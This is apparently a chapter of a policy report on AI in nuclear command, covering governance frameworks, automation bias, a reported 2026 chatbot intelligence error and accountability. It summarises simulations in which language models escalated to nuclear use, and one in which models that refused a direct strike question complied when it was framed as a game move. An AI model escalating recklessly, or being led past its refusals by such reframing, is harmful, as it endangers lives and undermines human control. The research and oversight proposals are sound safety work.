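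In the memorandum, Trump also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, along with its "associated guidance". That guidance included the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. The policy of keeping a human in the loop remains, because the administration had restated it to other governments a month earlier, but agencies lost a written ban they could apply to AI projects. Trump ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, and either could contain a similar ban. He set the same deadline for updating the directive on autonomous weapons, and it is unclear whether that directive will still refer to the 2020 principles.

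### Five principles from moral philosophy

The government texts list rules but give few reasons for them. Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues (2021) offer an argument in *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence*, drawing on the general ethics of AI and on just war theory, which concerns when and how people may fight. The lead author, Mariarosaria Taddeo, is a philosopher at Oxford, and her co-authors included researchers from the British defense ministry's science laboratory.

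One proposed framework first classifies military AI by its purpose. Some systems support an armed force, for example by managing supplies. A second group acts against an adversary without physical force, as in a cyber operation, and a third takes part in the use of physical force. The ethical problems accumulate along this scale. A weapon can have every fault of a supply program, such as bias or opacity, and can also kill people unlawfully.

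The authors then propose five principles:

1. **Justified and overridable uses.** An armed force should show that AI is a suitable solution to the problem and worth its risks, and people must be able to override it.
2. **Just and transparent systems and processes.** The system must respect the limits that just war theory sets, such as distinguishing soldiers from civilians, and people must be able to trace how it reached a result.
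3. **Human moral responsibility.** Only people can bear moral responsibility. Since many people contribute to what an AI system does, an institution must share out responsibility among designers, commanders and users.
4. **Meaningful human control.** People need enough understanding and authority to influence what happens, and how much control they need depends on the situation.
5. **Reliable AI systems.** A learning system can change after its developers test it, and an adversary can manipulate it, so monitoring must continue while it is in use.

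Most of this overlaps with the American list. The main addition is the demand for justification, which requires an armed force to ask whether it should use AI for a task at all before asking how to use it well. In nuclear command, software that predicts when a radar will need repair could probably meet that test. It would be much harder to justify software that advises a president on whether to retaliate, because nobody has real cases to show that its advice is sound.

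The framework covers defense in general, and its second principle raises a problem when applied to nuclear weapons. An AI system that helps plan the destruction of a city cannot become just through better software if just war theory forbids attacking the city.

### A checklist for nuclear command

The European Leadership Network, a London-based security policy group, has produced a detailed framework specifically for nuclear command, *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*. It covers AI as well as quantum technologies, cyberattacks, deepfakes, autonomous weapons and threats to satellites.

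The framework describes 14 risks in three categories. Technology-inherent risks, such as malfunction, come from the limits of the technology. Operational risks, such as automation bias and poor training, come from the people who use a system and the conditions they work in. Strategic risks affect relations between states or the balance of power, such as when rivalry pushes a government to deploy a system too early. For each risk, the framework recommends "guardrails", which may be technical assessments, training, best practices or public pledges. Each guardrail comes with questions for a government to ask itself.

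Suppose a defense ministry applies this checklist to the alert-ranking system from the previous section, which shows officers the most likely attacks first and sends the least likely ones to a log.

**Malfunction.** The ministry must explain its criteria for judging performance and how it validates the test results. It can count how often the system ranks a harmless event first and how often it sends a simulated launch to the log, though the accuracy of the second count depends on how realistic the simulations are. The framework permits new technology in nuclear command only where a state has done "thorough testing", but it does not define "thorough", so a strict official could conclude that no learning system qualifies for this task.

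The framework also calls for backup systems that run in parallel and for procedures that let people take over. That might mean a second screen that shows every alert unranked, and regular practice in using it. Officers who switched off a faulty warning tool would then have something else to use. The framework also recommends a fail-safe review, in which a state looks for ways its own nuclear systems could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority.

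The checklist asks how the ministry looks for weaknesses that a cyberattack could exploit. The ministry could usefully have a team of friendly attackers try to disguise a launch so that the software sends it to the log. The ministry must also know what normal operation looks like, or it may not recognize tampering.

**Automation bias and overreliance.** One question in the framework is whether there are measurable signs that people rely on the technology too much. The ministry could record how often officers reorder the list or open the log during a shift. If they did neither for a year, the rankings might be excellent, or the officers might have stopped checking. Supervisors could find out which by inserting practice alerts with deliberately wrong rankings. The framework recommends realistic simulation exercises of this general kind, along with regular tests of operators' skills.

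States should pledge to review and audit automated tasks, and the checklist includes a question about what would trigger a review. If the ministry reviews only alarms that reached senior officers, it will never examine a launch that the software wrongly sent to the log, so it also needs to inspect a sample of the logged alerts.

The same pledge would hold individuals responsible for errors "attributed to overreliance", but it does not identify which individuals. An officer with three minutes to judge an alarm may have had no practical alternative to trusting the list, and the engineer who set the threshold or the commander who approved the system may deserve more of the blame.

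To address the strategic risks, the ministry must define how the system may be used and enforce those limits. Otherwise, officials who bought the software to study old alerts could use it on live warnings during a crisis without new tests. The ministry must also consider what control a private supplier has, because a contractor that could update the model remotely might change the rankings after testing.

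**Limits on autonomy.** Under the framework, states should not delegate launch authority to machines or let autonomous systems select nuclear targets. The alert-ranking system has no launch authority and does not select targets, but the ministry must still explain how people can override it and how openly the ministry has described its fail-safe measures to allies and adversaries. The second question is one of the few about what other states know.

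A conscientious ministry would learn a good deal from these questions and could answer most of them without revealing secrets. But the framework sets no minimum standard for the answers, and the ministry assesses them itself. A ministry could answer every question poorly, keep the answers secret and still deploy the system.

The European Leadership Network's commentary *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) proposes a simpler minimum. Decision-makers must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The ranking system would fail this standard if advisers told a president about a "high-priority alert" without mentioning that software had assigned the priority.

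### Degrees of control and red lines

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has focused on what nuclear-armed states might agree on. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the lack of a shared definition of human control.

The SIPRI researchers therefore want states to work out what human oversight requires for each nuclear-related function. Control could then vary with the task, from a person authorizing every launch to someone later checking a maintenance program's results. This would be more precise than a general promise of human control, but governments would have to discuss what each part of their systems does.

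The researchers also suggest that nuclear-armed states identify specific attributes of AI systems that they find destabilizing. States could turn these into red lines that they commit never to cross. For example, they might rule out warning software that keeps learning after its final tests, or software that its operators cannot interrupt.

Red lines based on attributes would avoid the problem that China and the United States define NC3 differently. Su and colleagues report that in Chinese usage, NC3 refers primarily to the software and applications of technical command systems. The American definition also includes the infrastructure for monitoring threats, planning, making decisions and directing forces. A ban on some type of AI "in NC3" could therefore cover different equipment in each country. A ban on an attribute could apply wherever the software was installed, although states would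 still have to agree on how to recognize that attribute.

SIPRI's proposals also extend beyond a state's own command system. AI could help conventional weapons find and destroy an adversary's command centers or threaten its retaliatory forces. A state that feared this might adopt a policy of launching as soon as its sensors reported an attack. Its leaders would then have less time to check a warning, however carefully engineers had built and tested the warning software. Rules limited to a state's own nuclear command would not address this danger.

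For the near term, Su and colleagues recommend easily achievable goals and principles on accountability, safety and reliability testing, backed by technical standards and oversight mechanisms. They suggest pursuing these through the REAIM summits and Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, a discussion forum for nuclear-armed and other states. REAIM has looked less promising since its summit in A Coruña, four months after they published the report.

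### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Who should follow it | Functions covered | Accountability | Transparency | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US principles (2020) | Defense Department staff | All military AI; no nuclear clause | Staff remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | Relevant staff can audit methods, data and documents | No stated penalty; superiors can enforce them as internal policy |
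| Political Declaration (November 2023) | Endorsing states | All military AI; no nuclear clause | A responsible chain of command; senior oversight of high-consequence systems | A state's own defense personnel can audit; states release "appropriate information" | None; not legally binding |
| REAIM Blueprint (2024) | Endorsing states | All military AI, with human control of actions critical to nuclear use | Humans remain responsible and accountable | Better explainability | None; not legally binding |
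| REAIM Pathways (2026) | States, industry, researchers and civil society | All military AI; no nuclear clause | Clear chains of command, audit trails and investigations | Voluntary exchanges, within the limits of national security | None for the state, which may investigate its own staff |
| Taddeo and colleagues (2021) | Defense institutions | National defense in general | Institutions assign moral responsibility to people | People can trace how a system reached its result | None; a scholarly proposal |
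| European Leadership Network framework | States with nuclear weapons | Nuclear command and nuclear decisions | Audits; individuals answer for errors caused by overreliance | Only transparent systems enter nuclear command; states explain safeguards to others | Individuals may face consequences; the state faces none |
| Su and colleagues (2025) | Mainly nuclear-armed states | Nuclear command, nuclear forces and conventional weapons that threaten them | Shared principles, backed by oversight mechanisms | Signals and exchanges between states | States would design the oversight |

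Where these frameworks assign blame, they leave the state to investigate its own people. None gives a foreign government, a court or the public a right to inspect a system or demand an explanation after a false alarm. Nuclear secrecy makes this understandable, but it means a government could break every rule in the table without outsiders knowing.

### Do ethical rules legitimize nuclear weapons?

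Some critics reject ethical guidelines for nuclear AI altogether. They argue that if using a nuclear weapon is always immoral or unlawful, a well-tested and accountable system does not make it acceptable. Rules for such a system may make nuclear weapons look like a normal policy tool that only needs good management. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) bans the weapons outright, so a state that has joined it might reasonably hesitate to endorse a text on how others should control theirs.

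The legal part of this argument is disputed. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether this held when a state's survival was at stake. The moral part does not depend on the court's opinion. A practical worry is that voters who believe AI has made an arsenal safer may put less pressure on their government to give it up. This is plausible but would be difficult to measure.

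Defenders of the rules reply that they are interim measures, needed because nuclear weapons exist, disarmament talks are blocked and an accident could happen in the meantime. *Beyond the Rome Declaration* describes risk reduction as an immediate way to lower the danger, rather than an alternative to disarmament. It comments on the Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026). In the text British Pugwash published as *Rome Declaration*, the signatories call for both urgent disarmament negotiations and steps that would help sooner, including lower alert levels and more time for decisions.

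Critics can answer that interim measures tend to last. Since 1970, the NPT has required its members to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith, but all five of its nuclear-weapon states still have nuclear arsenals. A rule's wording can also permit more than its supporters intend. The Rome signatories call for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, which suggests that careful integration might be acceptable.

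The objection is stronger against some rules than others. A ban on letting a machine launch a nuclear weapon does not imply that a person may launch one. The objection applies more to a checklist for good practice, because a government could cite its answers as proof that its arsenal is ethical. The clause that negotiators removed from the Political Declaration was a borderline case, because it called for human control of decisions that critics think nobody should make. The Blueprint addressed much of that concern by adding a phrase about a world free of nuclear weapons, and 61 states accepted it. Leaving the clause out in 2023 brought no visible progress on disarmament. It also did little harm at first, because France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already made the same promise in their joint paper.

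## Does a human in the loop keep the decision in human hands?

Nearly every promise and framework described so far relies on a person who can reject a machine's output. That person's formal authority is easy to preserve, because the president can keep the codes and the launch crews can keep their keys, but it is harder to ensure that human judgment still affects the outcome once software has selected the evidence, drafted the options and set the pace of the decision.

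### How software can shape a choice

In the alert-ranking system from the previous two sections, for example, the officer has full authority to reject anything on the list, but cannot retrieve an alert that the software has sent to the log unless they know it exists.

Software can also influence a decision through the options it presents. The Arms Control Association describes decision-support tools for conventional warfare that give commanders a menu of possible responses. Some of an adversary's command posts may serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and military staff are supposed to check for this before they recommend a strike. If the software's developers gave too little weight to the risk of hitting such a post, or its data omitted the post's nuclear role, the strike could appear on the menu as an ordinary option. A commander could then choose it freely without realizing that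 the adversary might mistake it for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

A third influence is the confidence score on the officer's display. If the screen shows a 94 percent likelihood of attack, that number may measure only how closely the sensor data resemble the simulated attacks used to train the program. The Arms Control Association warns that a program trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks could learn warning signs that mean little in practice. It might then mistake a conventional strike, or a single nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, for the start of an all-out attack, and the officer would still see a high score.

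Finally, fast software can shorten the time people feel they have to object, even though a missile's flight time is unchanged. If an assessment appears within seconds, senior officers may expect a human response almost as quickly. Checking the assessment against the original data still takes as long as before, so an officer who wants to check it has to hold up the conference.

### Shanahan on false confidence

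Jack Shanahan is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon program that began by using AI to analyze drone video. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) supports the international consensus that only people should authorize a launch. But he argues that this consensus overshadows the less understood danger that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive.

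He describes four ways this could happen:

- **Connected systems.** An error in one model could spread to others that use its output. By the time it reached a leader, several systems might appear to agree when all of them had repeated the same mistake.
- **Systems outside nuclear command.** AI in conventional weapons, sensors and intelligence networks could influence a nuclear decision without the decision-makers knowing that AI was involved.
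- **Language models.** Staff might use one to draft a routine assessment, and others might later build nuclear options on it without knowing where the text came from.
- **AI agents.** These are programs that carry out tasks across several systems with little supervision. Shanahan expects that people will find it harder to enforce limits on what agents must not do than to direct them toward a task.

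The second and third routes are the most immediate. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations are taking "a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. A rule that covered only nuclear command systems would therefore miss most of the AI that could affect a president's view of a crisis.

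Shanahan wants leaders to require disclosure whenever staff use generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options. He also wants studies that trace AI's influence through conventional systems, and red teaming, in which friendly testers look for ways to make a system fail. He cites no case in which AI misled a nuclear decision-maker, and he accepts that some of the effects may differ little from those of older technology. His argument rests mainly on how closely the systems are connected. An incident that closely fits his third route, though outside nuclear command, came to light a year after he published his argument.

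### The Chinese ship

On September 18, 2026, CNN reported, citing four anonymous sources, that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of a false intelligence report. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes the story at length, and Feng (2026), *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, summarizes other details in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

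According to Feng, an analyst at Special Operations Command had a chatbot merge public information with classified intercepts about the ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then had AI write up the results, and the report circulated within the military.

The military planned to intercept the ship based on the report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

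Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the CNN report does not make clear exactly how the analyst used AI or how officials found the error. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistaken identification to the analyst, while the extracts from CNN attribute it to the chatbot. The claim that the episode almost started a war is one anonymous person's judgment, and a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic crisis.

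Even so, the incident shows that having a human in the loop may guarantee little. An analyst wrote the report, other people planned the operation, and armed personnel would have carried it out. Any of them could have objected, yet the false identification went uncorrected until shortly before the boarding. The report apparently did not make clear that AI had helped produce it, since officials had to discover this for themselves.

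People also caught the error, which is the best argument for keeping them involved. But they had time to recheck because the ship posed no immediate threat. A warning team with three minutes to judge a missile alarm would not have time to investigate an intelligence report in the same way.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming program at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence analysts have always failed to question their sources or explain their uncertainty. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from.

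### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error caused by automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it, as the analyst may have done. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. An officer who never opened the log of low-ranked alerts could make the second kind of error without seeing any bad advice.

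In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task, with or without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. On the monitoring task, people without the computer did better than people with it. Those with the computer missed events that it failed to report, and some followed its recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them.

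In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the security task of identifying aircraft. Some participants received advice from an AI tool and others from a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias leveled off among people who knew the most. Task difficulty and participants' confidence in their own ability also affected how they used the advice.

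This pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could do harm if it led officers to trust the system more without teaching them how it fails. It also shows that people can reject good advice. For example, an officer who had seen many false alarms might dismiss a correct warning.

Neither experiment measured how often nuclear warning officers would accept a false alarm. Horowitz and Kahn tested members of the public, who faced no real consequences, while warning officers are trained and work in teams. Training and teamwork should reduce some errors, but fear and time pressure could increase others. The experiments show that the bias exists and varies with knowledge and circumstances. A military would need to test its own crews to measure the size of the bias among them.

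Reports from recent wars suggest that trained personnel can also defer to software when the workload is heavy. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that military personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that selected targets early in the Gaza war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. On the first day of the Iran war, the United States struck about 1,000 targets with the help of Maven, a command-and-control system. One strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Outdated data probably caused the error, though Maven's exact role is still in question.

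These cases are weaker evidence of automation bias than a controlled experiment would be, because exhaustion, bad data or a commander's willingness to accept civilian deaths could produce the same result. They still show that people can formally approve a decision with very little checking.

### Language models in simulated crises

Automation bias would matter less if the software gave consistently good advice. Researchers have placed language models in simulated international crises to study what they recommend.

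In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated their conflicts, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered the models' answers.

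In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. Each played the leader of one of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modeled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the other side's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. Neither side could see the other's choice until both had moved. The program also sometimes replaced an action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was unintended.

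At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those intended for limited military strikes, in 95 percent of the games. The rates differed by model:

| Model | Nuclear alerts, threats or other signals | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
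| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column shows GPT-5.2 reaching all-out war twice, but both times it had chosen a lesser action that the accident rule then escalated. Gemini chose all-out war once.

Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details. The result still matters for nuclear command because officials might test a model on open-ended planning questions and then consult it during a missile alarm.

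None of the models chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks, and after 18 percent of those that reached tactical nuclear use.

The game's rules probably explain part of this. The side that escalated further on a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Both models had the results of earlier turns, so they could have learned that escalation tended to work. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A real president who launched a full attack would have to expect retaliation from whatever enemy forces survived.

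Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistics on every finding, and that newer models may behave differently. The 95 percent figure applies to these three models under these rules and is not an estimate of how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a later study with a very different design, found far less nuclear use. The researchers asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 short scenarios written by specialists in international relations. Half of the scenarios concerned escalation in a crisis and gave the models five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which country the model advised and how they described the danger,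 and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Less than 2 percent of any model's answers recommended nuclear use, and none of Claude Sonnet 4.5's did.

This result is hard to compare with Payne's. In a game, a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons, while each answer in the benchmark is a single recommendation. The benchmark also had no opponent and no score. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat either result as a model's fixed character, because the design of the test can have a large effect.

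The benchmark's consistency findings may be more useful to someone buying a decision-support tool. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An adviser who asked once would see one confident recommendation, with no sign that asking again might produce a different one.

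Consistency would not make the advice safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, at 1.9 percent. It also had the highest rate of recommending no escalation, at 58 percent.

The models also recommended nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10 percent). Some of this variation may be reasonable, since countries have different forces and doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate for three models by 4 to 8 percentage points. Staff could therefore influence the advice unintentionally through their choice of words.

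A model's advice can change with the language and framing of the request. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models play a game in which only one of two fictional countries had nuclear weapons. When only the language changed and the earlier moves stayed the same, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, according to the summary by Jensen and colleagues. Several models also refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about launching a strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A military therefore could not assume that a model that refused in one test would also refuse in a tool that presented the question differently.

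These simulations can show that a model's advice is unstable or changes under a deadline, but not what a president would do with that advice. No human leader took part in the Payne or Jensen studies, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. They recommend collecting expert answers to the same scenarios and studying whether a model's tendencies affect decisions people and machines make together. Researchers would also need to test the complete tool, because its instructions, documents and connections to other software could change its behavior.

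### The case that AI can improve human judgment

Defenders of AI in nuclear command can reply that people misread data, defend their first impressions and become tired or frightened. Software that reduced the total number of errors could make nuclear command safer even if people sometimes trusted it too much. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning and track an adversary's forces more consistently, though he thinks the risks would probably outweigh the benefits if AI greatly accelerated decisions or reduced human involvement.

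Software could also check people's work. In the case of the Chinese ship, a second program might have compared the report with the original manifest and flagged that the evidence did not support the report's conclusion. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that Palantir, which makes Maven, changed the software after the Minab strike so that it would recheck its underlying intelligence before making recommendations. It is not yet clear whether that change reduces errors.

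A second model used to check the first might repeat its mistake if both were trained on the same data, and officers could take the agreement as confirmation. A better check would use different data and show officers the evidence that conflicts with an alarm. It would help most if officers had already recorded their own assessment, because they could then compare the two.

A tool meant only to cast doubt on alarms could still persuade officers to dismiss a real attack. For a country with submarines that could retaliate later, that error might be less harmful than launching on a false alarm. A country with a small arsenal that an enemy could destroy on the ground might weigh the two errors differently.

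The argument that AI gives leaders more time depends on a similar condition. When software finishes an assessment two minutes sooner, leaders gain those minutes only if procedures reserve them for human deliberation.

### What real control would require

A person who approves a machine's assessment needs time to examine it, information from other sources, training in how the machine fails, and freedom to reject the assessment. These conditions are stricter than requiring a human in the loop, but researchers and officials have already proposed parts of each.

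The European Leadership Network's proposed minimum, described in the previous section, would give decision-makers enough time to disregard an AI assessment. The time available depends heavily on nuclear strategy, because the ten-minute limit applies only to a president who wants to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads arrive. A government could therefore strengthen human control more by relying less on rapid launch than by redesigning the displays that decision-makers use.

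Dual phenomenology requires two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. That protection could weaken if one AI system merged satellite and radar data, because a fault in the software could affect both. Officers should be able to see each source separately, and at least one channel for warning the president should bypass the AI system.

People also need to know which information came from AI. Shanahan's proposed disclosure rule covers only assessments that support nuclear options, so it would not have applied to the report on the Chinese ship. A rule for all intelligence reports might have alerted officials sooner, but they would still have needed access to the original intelligence to see that the identification was wrong.

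Training should include practice alerts that the software fails to show, as well as the wrongly ranked ones described in the previous section. Officers also need enough experience working without the software to notice when its output looks strange. The Arms Control Association recommends that the United States keep the multiple levels of human oversight in its older nuclear command systems when it replaces the equipment. Otherwise, modernization could remove routine tasks, such as comparing two readings by hand, that also keep officers familiar with the raw data.

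**Freedom to refuse.** An officer must be able to reject an AI assessment without first proving it wrong. When Stanislav Petrov reported a malfunction in 1983, he could not prove that the alarm was false. A government could protect officers who question a warning while still expecting launch crews to carry out a lawful presidential order. Letting crews disobey a valid order would conflict with the requirement that the weapons always work when the president orders their use.

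Formal permission to overrule the software may not be enough to keep the decision in human hands. If officers face more blame for wrongly overruling the software than for following it, most will follow it. Supervisors could reduce that pressure by judging how carefully an officer examined the evidence, not only whether the decision was correct.

States may have reasons to limit human control over nuclear decisions. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because people have less control. A government that wanted its threats to look unavoidable could see human hesitation as a weakness.

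The four conditions would rule out giving an officer only a few seconds to approve the alert-ranking system's top alert on a single screen. The officer would need the unranked alerts, a separate sensor reading, practice with wrong rankings and the authority to report that the warning was unconfirmed. If all of that could not fit into three minutes, the state would have to simplify the officer's task, allow more time or keep the system out of live warning.

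## Who is accountable when AI has shaped a nuclear decision?

An officer who had no time to question a machine's warning may still be the first to take the blame if the warning proves false. Whether that is fair depends partly on what accountability means, since the word covers moral blame, criminal liability, political answerability and a state's responsibility under international law.

### Four kinds of accountability

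Moral blame falls on people who did wrong and could have acted differently. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the usual conditions: the person decided freely, understood the situation and was able to act on that understanding. No current warning software meets these conditions, which fits the principle of Taddeo and colleagues that only people bear moral responsibility.

To hold someone criminally liable, a court must find that the person broke a law, usually with a particular state of mind. A military court, for example, can try an officer for neglecting a duty. International courts can convict commanders who failed to prevent or punish war crimes by their subordinates.

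There is disagreement about what a commander must have known to be held criminally responsible. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a paper about autonomous cyber weapons, compares two tests. In the Blaškić case, judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required information that had put the commander on notice, and held that knowing of a low risk was not enough. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, also covers military commanders who "should have known". A commander who knew only that a warning tool sometimes made mistakes would probably escape conviction under the Blaškić test. Only two of the nine nuclear-armed states, France and the United Kingdom, have joined the court, and a false alert would rarely involve a war crime.

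Political answerability is the duty of leaders to explain themselves to legislators and voters, who can remove them from office. It applies even when the leader is not at fault. A defense minister might resign over a software error they were never told about. But legislators or voters have to find out about the error, which is far from certain when nuclear command is secret.

Under international law, a state answers to other states for the conduct of its armed forces. Malik and colleagues conclude that this holds whether a person or a machine took the last step, so a government could not defend itself by blaming the software. However, a state is responsible only if it has broken an obligation, and raising the alert level of its forces usually does not break one.

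An incident can lead to one of these kinds of accountability without the others. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's automated combat system had correctly recorded the plane as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them. The United States later paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability, and no one faced criminal charges.

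### A false alert

Suppose a nuclear-armed state adds a machine-learning tool to its warning center that merges satellite and radar data into one confidence score for each possible attack. A satellite detects heat from a pipeline explosion while a radar tracks falling space debris. The tool treats them as parts of one missile attack and raises the confidence score from 15 to 92 percent. The head of government puts the nuclear forces on alert. Eleven minutes later, a second radar finds no missiles and the alert ends. No one dies, but a rival state has seen bombers take off and has put its own forces on alert.

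| Person | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The training data contained few examples of debris. A recent update made the tool less likely to miss an attack and more likely to raise a false alarm. | Delayed the update or displayed a warning when the data were unfamiliar |
| Tester | An earlier version had sometimes merged unrelated objects. The tester reported this in an annex. | Put the fault in the summary and asked to test the update |
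| Certifying officer | No one had tested the update. The officer had read the summary but not the annex, and superiors wanted the tool in service quickly. | Refused to approve the update |
| Duty crew | The score was 92 percent, and their instructors had called the tool reliable. They had three minutes and could not see which objects it had merged. | Reported the warning as unconfirmed |
| Commander | The crew had high confidence. The commander knew that the tool was new but not that the update was untested. | Asked what each sensor showed separately |
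| Head of government | Advisers said an attack was "highly likely" and did not mention the software. | Waited for the second radar, or relied less on rapid launch in earlier planning |

No one knew all of these facts, but a different decision at almost any point could have prevented the alert.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can cause harm for which no one is justly responsible. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies how it will behave. Operators who follow the manual can predict what the machine will do, so they accept responsibility for using it, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the specification. But some learning machines change their own rules in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control them. One of Matthias's examples is an office elevator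 that adapts to traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer did not program that behavior and could not have foreseen it.

Unlike the elevator, the warning tool does not learn while in service. Its behavior changed on a known date, when the supplier updated it, and the state could have tested it again.

Matthias also discusses a closer parallel, a program for diagnosing lung cancer. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but took less care to prevent false alarms. Matthias thinks the programmer is not to blame for false alarms if the limitation was clear beforehand, because society has accepted the risk for the sake of the benefits. The supplier of the warning tool made a similar choice. But the people of the rival state never accepted the risk of a false alert, and many citizens of the state using the tool may not know the tool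 exists.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers did not control the decision, because they built the aircraft to make its own choices. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Yet Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, as the minimum respect owed to the enemy. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because either no one is answerable for the deaths or an officer is blamed for something they could not control.

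How far this argument applies depends on how much the machine decides. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, like artillery that may miss, the officer who orders its use is responsible. The warning tool has no aims and did not choose a target, so by Sparrow's reasoning the certifying officer and the commander accepted the risk of its errors when they put it into service.

Sparrow also argues that human approval does not remove the problem if the person relies on AI for crucial information. He gives the example of a fighter pilot who destroys an object because software has labeled it hostile. The duty crew relied on the confidence score in much the same way. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article on AI advice about nuclear weapons, asks whether the operator or the developer should be held accountable if such advice leads to escalation.

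In the false-alert case, the certifying officer was at fault for approving an update that no one had tested. Matthias and Sparrow have a stronger argument if everyone was careful. Suppose the tester had examined the update thoroughly and found nothing, the crew had trained on the tool's known faults, and the commander had checked each sensor. If the tool still caused a false alert, there might be no one to blame.

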